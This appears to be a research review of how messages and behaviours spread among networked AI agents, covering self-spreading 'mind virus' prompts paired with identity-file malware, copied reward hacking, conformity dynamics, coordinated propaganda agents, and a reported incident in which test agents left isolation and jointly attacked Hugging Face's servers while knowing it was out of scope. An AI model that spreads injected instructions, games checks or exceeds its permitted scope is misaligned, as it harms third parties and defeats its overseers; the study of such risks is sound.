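These results suggest that mind viruses spread unusually easily in the basic chain. The researchers then built a local imitation of Moltbook, where messages had to spread through posts. Some posts converted the first agent, but none of that agent's own posts converted a second one, even when the message was harmless. Other posts distracted the agents, and those that adopted the message reworded it until it lost its effect.

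The researchers had some success only when they combined a message with conventional malware that rewrote the identity file. About 60% of attempts succeeded over one hop, from one agent to another, with Gemini 3 Flash and about 5% with GPT-5.4, but none did with Claude Haiku 4.5. Since the malware replaced the file directly, the message only had to persuade agents to run it. On the real Moltbook, the researchers found about 2,000 posts that tried to start something like a mind virus, but no clear case of one that spread over several hops.

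The researchers consider the risk real but currently limited. An attacker who controls one agent in a coding team can usually reach the underlying computer already, and on a social network it may be easier to publish thousands of posts than to persuade agents to do so. A mind virus would be more useful inside a company where only certain agents can access valuable data and outsiders can reach those agents only through other agents. It could also be hard to remove once widespread, because any agents that still held the idea could convert the others again.

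### Would a warning keep working?

The most effective precaution was a paragraph added to the identity file. It warned agents that some messages are designed to spread themselves and told them to refuse any request to do something and pass the message on. This stopped the action messages completely in the main tests. In many cases, the warned agent also persuaded the adopter to remove the message from its own identity file. In those cases, the warning both protected the new agent and removed an existing source of the message.

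The researchers tested more than 150 new messages on warned Claude Haiku 4.5 agents to see whether any could get around the warning. None spread beyond one hop. The best cryptocurrency message converted about 5% of the agents it reached. At that rate, each adopter would need more than 20 meetings for the idea to grow, assuming new adopters converted others at the same rate. A few other agents agreed to carry out the action but refused to pass the idea on, which also ended the chain.

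This is good evidence that the warning isn't tied to particular wording. But the adapted messages all came from similar methods and were tested on only one model. An attacker might combine a message with a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to ignore its rules, so that the agent disregards the warning. The warning could also do harm if it makes agents refuse legitimate requests, such as a request to tell teammates to stop using a faulty file.

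The warning probably works because the messages had to ask openly for the behaviour it forbids. Agents tended to stop passing on messages that made the request less clearly. Influence that spreads without any request would be harder to recognise.

### Spreading without being asked

Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, studied one such form. They biased a single agent towards a concept, such as a particular animal, by adding text to its prompt that had no meaningful connection to the concept. The bias then spread through a network of six agents. It weakened as it spread, but even distant agents still mentioned the concept more often than usual. A bias that weakens at each step may not keep spreading in a large network, since the growth condition assumes a constant p. But a warning about suspicious requests probably wouldn't stop it, because the agents receive no request.

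Agents can also copy behaviour that nobody recommends. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on six frontier models. The agents had tasks with automated checks, and some cheated by passing the checks without properly doing the work. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat that had been accepted.

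In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The 44% isn't a value for p, because an agent may have several cheating neighbours. Cheating also carried over to a new problem, where agents had no teammates' submissions to copy. Of those that had previously seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

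Labelling a cheat as rejected protected agents much less than the mind-virus warning did. Vaid found that most agents still copied a cheat with that label, and that 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat. The comparison is imperfect, because the label only marked one submission as failed, whereas the warning specified what kind of message to refuse and why. Cheating could also help agents pass their checks, while adopting a mind virus usually did nothing for their assigned work. A fairer comparison would use an explicit warning against copying cheats.

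## What would set off a cascade among agents?

An idea can spread among agents even if it includes no instruction to pass it on. If agents copy what most others are doing, a small lead for one option can grow until nearly all of them choose it. A few persistent agents, a feed ranked by likes or a team with a common goal could start the same process. Agents can also end up doing the same thing without influencing one another, because they run on the same model or face the same problem.

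### Following the majority

*AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2026) measures how strongly agents follow a majority when they have no other reason to choose. The experiment, first described in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (2025), tested ten Claude, GPT and Llama models from 2023 and 2024. Each agent started with one of two meaningless options, the letters k and z. The researchers then picked one agent at a time, showed it what all the others had chosen and asked which option it wanted to support. The agents had no memory, and nothing in the prompt told them to agree.

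Let m be the group's average opinion, from −1 (all choose z) to 1 (all choose k). The probability that the next agent chooses k is roughly

P(m) = (1 + tanh(βm))/2,

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures the pull of the majority. At β = 0, the agent in effect tosses a coin. The formula fitted every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which sometimes went against a small majority.

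Suppose 28 of 50 agents support k and 22 support z, so m = 6/50 = 0.12. If β is 0.5, the next agent chooses k 53% of the time. That is less than the 56% who already support k, so the lead tends to shrink. If β is 1.5, the agent chooses k 59% of the time, and the lead tends to grow.

The dividing line is β = 1. Below it, no consensus forms. Above it, opinion settles where further updates no longer change it on average:

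m* = tanh(βm*).

At β = 1.5, the solution is m* ≈ 0.86, so 93% of the agents agree. Complete agreement within a reasonable time needs a higher β, about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

For most models, β fell as groups grew, so each model had a largest size at which its agents could still agree completely. The table gives that size and the β that the logarithm rule implies there:

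| Model | Largest group that agrees | β at that size |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | About 30 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | About 80 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | More than 1,000 | Above 3.5 at 1,000 agents |

De Marzo and colleagues compare these sizes with Dunbar's number, an estimate of how many relationships a person can maintain, which researchers usually put between 150 and 250. No people did the task, and Dunbar's number doesn't measure how many people can agree on a letter. This weakens the conclusion in AlphaGalileo's press release about the study, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, that language models are better than people at reaching a shared solution. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, adds that Dunbar's number is disputed and that people coordinate through language, relationships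 and institutions. A thousand people who could see that 900 others had picked k might agree as easily as the agents did.

The agents also had almost no other information to base their choices on, since the prompt didn't include even the agent's own previous choice. An agent with a task, a memory and reasons for its view could have a much lower β.

### When agents already have a preference

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, replaced the letters with 100 pairs of real opinions, such as "pro-immigration" and "anti-immigration". They tested nine models, including GPT-5 mini and a small version of Gemini 2.5. Their formula has an extra term:

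P(m) = (1 + tanh(β(m + h)))/2.

Here h is the model's own preference, which works like an extra lead for one side. If β is above 1 and the preference is weak enough, a group can stay at the position its members would not normally choose, simply because most of them currently hold it. The condition is

|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β).

The limit rises from about 0.14 at β = 1.5 to 0.43 at β = 3, so a stronger majority pull can override a stronger preference.

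More than 60% of the opinion pairs met this condition for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for the Gemini model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. For example, groups of 50 Gemma agents that started evenly split always came to favour "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". When 90% of the agents in a group started out favouring "biological sex classification", nearly every group continued to favour it. But on energy, Gemma agents came to favour renewables over fossil fuels whatever the starting split.

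The researchers call the first outcome "collective misalignment" and argue that tests of single agents can't rule it out. Their point about testing holds, though the term may sound more alarming than it should, since it covers any departure from a group's usual choice, even between pizza and pasta. The study also cites Flint and colleagues, who found that interaction can amplify, suppress or even reverse individual agents' biases.

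These results are hard to apply to other agents for two reasons. In this study, β stayed level or rose slightly as groups grew, whereas in the earlier one it usually fell. The researchers also turned off or minimized reasoning in the models that have it. In the experiments by Soffer and colleagues, models followed a wrong majority half as often when asked to reason first.

### Agents that never change their minds

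A temporary minority can have a permanent effect on such a group. De Marzo and colleagues added stubborn agents, which always supported one side, and later removed them. When 35 stubborn agents joined 50 ordinary ones, the group switched sides on the gender question and did not switch back after the 35 left. Even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect on the group's position on the energy question.

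For some opinions, fewer than 10 stubborn agents per 100 ordinary ones were enough to tip the group. A group is harder to tip when the majority's pull, measured by β, is stronger. For a model with no preference, the study's equations put the tipping point at about 10 stubborn agents per 100 ordinary ones at β = 1.5, and about 32 at β = 3. Agents respond to the balance of opinion they see, so a few accounts that post constantly could have the effect of many.

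Committed minorities can also change conventions among agents that meet in pairs. In a 2025 experiment, the two agents in each pair chose a name for something and had an incentive to choose the same one. Groups settled on a common name without central direction, but a small minority that insisted on another name could then make the rest switch. Because agents benefited from matching, switching made sense once enough partners used the new name. Similarly, in a 2018 experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues, a committed minority of about 25% could overturn a convention among people.

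One stubborn agent may be enough when opinions are a matter of degree. idw's *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026) describes research at CISPA, a German centre for cybersecurity, on an agent that persistently argues for one position without altering anyone's instructions. The researchers used the Friedkin–Johnsen model from social science, in which each agent's next opinion combines its first opinion with those of its neighbours:

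xᵢ(t + 1) = s·xᵢ(0) + (1 − s)·Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ(t).

Here s is how firmly the agent holds to its first opinion, and wᵢⱼ is the share of its attention that it gives to agent j. Suppose that one agent's opinion is fixed at 1, and all the others start at 0 and give that agent a share w of their attention. Their opinion settles at

x = (1 − s)w / (1 − (1 − s)(1 − w)).

If the other agents have no attachment to their initial views (s = 0), they eventually move all the way to 1, however little weight (w) they give the stubborn agent. If s = 0.2 and w = 0.1, they stop at 0.29. Raising w to 0.3 moves them to 0.55. A stubborn agent therefore has the most influence when it is well connected and the others are only weakly attached to their initial views.

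*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) reports that this model describes groups of agents from several model families surprisingly accurately. Its prediction differs sharply from that of the majority formula, under which 49 agents that already agree would usually outvote one stubborn agent. The predictions differ because agents in this model average their opinions, while agents in the majority formula choose between two options. One agent may therefore sway a group that exchanges estimates more easily than a group that votes.

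### Likes and planted accounts

*Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) tested the effects of likes and planted accounts on agents. It can't show which influenced agents more, because it tested the two separately and mainly measured different outcomes. The Chinese technology outlet 科技行者 reported on the experiment in September 2026 in *当AI社交网络里的机器人开始互相点赞，会发生什么？*.

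In each run, 12 agents with assigned characters wrote posts and voted on one another's posts for six rounds. In the test of likes, some agents saw only the topic, while others also saw five posts ranked by likes. The ranked feed made the agents' final posts more alike, but only by about 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1 in four small models and by 0.011 in three larger ones.

The effect on opinions was less consistent. Among initially opposed agents, the share that kept their position fell by 3.9 percentage points in the small models, almost entirely because of one model, Qwen 3.5 4B. In the larger models it fell by 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. The comparison group saw no posts by others, so any of these effects may come from reading other agents' posts rather than from the likes.

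The other test compared one planted account with four, with agents seeing the same number of planted posts in both cases. Four accounts moved agents' positions slightly further in the small models and slightly less far in the larger ones, but neither difference was statistically significant. This suggests that extra accounts help a campaign mainly by getting its posts seen more often. The test doesn't show how much the planted posts moved agents overall.

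Ranking could still matter by showing every agent the same few posts. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) adds random variation to each agent's feed to prevent this.

### A team that knows its members

Agents can amplify a message without any of them being persuaded of it. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) studied this on a simulated version of X in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*. According to Ballon (2026), in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*, ten of the 50 agents were told to promote a fictional candidate and spread a hashtag, while the other 40 acted as ordinary users. In one version, the ten operators knew only the goal. In a second, they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third, they also held regular strategy sessions and voted on a plan.

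The operators coordinated almost as much when they only knew who their teammates were as when they held strategy sessions. They reposted one another, adopted the same talking points and reused posts that had done well. One said it wanted to repost a message because the message had "already gained engagement from several teammates". Runs with 500 agents gave consistent results.

The agents organised the campaign themselves, but people had chosen the goal and the team, so the coordination shows that agents can carry out a shared goal together, not that they spread goals to one another. The researchers warn that such campaigns could change people's beliefs, but this simulation of agents couldn't test that. In a network of agents, ten coordinated accounts could look like a growing majority and trigger the majority-following described above.

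### The Hugging Face incident

In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, agents joined one another on a large scale outside a planned experiment on influence. The fullest account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research studied more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning.

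OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some found a way to leave messages for others. One agent concluded that its task was impossible and asked for help, and within three hours 53 agents had posted on the same message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 had taken part and about 700 had joined the attack.

Most of the agents joined within hours. About 20% of those on the board were involved when one agent confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, and the share then quickly rose above 90%. This resembles a cascade, because agents that joined published results and gave out work that drew in others, without further effort from whoever had started the board. But it was also partly a broadcast, since they all read the same board. Chance may have mattered too, since the same agents had set up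 another board five hours earlier that never became as popular, as Cotra (2026) notes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

METR had AI agents classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Learning about or gaining access to the test's scoring program | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
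| Obtaining shared computing resources or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever was available | 44 |
| Following an assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had been told to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR didn't check these classifications carefully, but they suggest that shared goals explain much of the joining. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be attacked in the required way, so many agents faced the same obstacle. These agents had worked out how to produce the right answers but wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they got them. An agent looking for a way around that check had a reason to join even if nobody urged it to.

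Other agents may still have influenced how it pursued that goal. An agent's stated reason shows why it thought the attack was useful, but not what first drew its attention to the attack. The sudden rise in participation suggests that seeing others succeed mattered, although their success was also evidence that the attack could work. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued, citing both the shared obstacle and the example of others: "However task impossible, peers doing it."

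Direct persuasion is easier to see in what agents did for the group. Some recruited others for experiments that would probably make the volunteers fail their own tasks. One agent hesitated because it still had a very large budget, but agreed after others told it to go ahead. When another tried to postpone an experiment it had promised to run, a third pressed it to keep its word, arguing that it had little to lose and that the result would help hundreds of others.

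Arguments could also restrain agents. When one agent proposed emailing a real researcher to ask for access to data, another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first dropped the idea. However, ethical objections rarely limited what agents did, and METR found no agent that tried to alert a human.

Running the same model may partly explain why agents joined, but we can't tell from the incident how much it mattered. About 95% of the agents involved ran one unreleased OpenAI model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents often understood cryptic messages immediately, perhaps because copies of one model were working on similar tasks. A researcher told METR that OpenAI had also trained agents to collaborate in some situations, so they may have shared a habit of helping. Yet only a small share of all the agents OpenAI had started ever used the board, so sharing a model was evidently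 not enough without an impossible task, a way to communicate or some other trigger.

Researchers could separate the causes by recreating the moment when an agent finds the board and then changing the model, removing the appeals for help or giving the agent a solvable task. METR couldn't do this with the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. We also can't tell whether interest in the attack would have faded by itself, because many agents stopped running at the same moment on 12 July, apparently for an outside reason, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

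### Do copies of one model move together?

Copies of a model tend to react alike to the same text, which can look like a cascade even when none of them has influenced another. On the message board, for example, one agent created a personal mailbox, and nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently. The first explicit copying came after that, when an agent looked at someone's mailbox and decided to copy it. Someone who saw only the messages would have taken all three for one spreading habit.

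Copies of the same model also share biases. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) found biases in networked LLMs that didn't depend on the agents' initial opinions, and added a term to the Friedkin–Johnsen model to represent them. If all the agents lean the same way, they can drift in that direction together regardless of what any of them argues.

Small distortions in how a model expresses opinions can also add up. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found distortions in all four models it tested. Two GPT-5.4 models made opinions more extreme in both directions, Llama 4 Scout shifted them all downwards, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strengthened the negative ones. Lopsided distortions built up into a confident but wrong consensus when agents held their views loosely, but the effect was small when agents stayed anchored to their first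 opinions.

Mixing models should therefore help if their biases differ. It should also slow a message that persuades only some of them. Suppose a message converts half of the agents it reaches that run one model and none that run another. Among copies of the first model, it spreads if each adopter meets more than two new agents. If half the population runs the second model, each adopter must meet more than four for the message to spread.

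Majority-following is harder to stop in this way. In a mixed group, the formula by De Marzo and colleagues implies that a small lead grows whenever the agents' average β is above 1. A group with equal numbers of agents at β = 3 and β = 0.5 has an average of 1.75, so it would still move towards one side. Different models can also persuade each other directly, as happened in most of the mixed pairs that Laustsen and colleagues tested.

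Agents may be more independent when they know that others run a different model. When Soffer and colleagues labelled the members of a wrong majority as GPT models, models from other families followed it 6.9% of the time, down from 13.3%. When the label named the model's own family, the rate was 16.4%, a rise that could be due to chance. People showed a much larger difference in a 1990 experiment that the researchers cite. They followed a wrong majority 58% of the time when it came from their own group and 8% when it came from another.

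Only the labels on the scripted answers differed, so this result doesn't show the effect of real differences between models. The labels also made little difference when models reasoned before answering. In the same experiments, adding an ally with a different label backfired, so adding one outsider to a team of copies could too.

Using copies of one model also has an advantage, because a precaution that works on one copy should work on the others. The warning against self-spreading messages, for example, protected one Claude Haiku 4.5 agent after another. If the agents ran on different models, developers would have to test the warning on each model, and the least resistant one could keep a message spreading.
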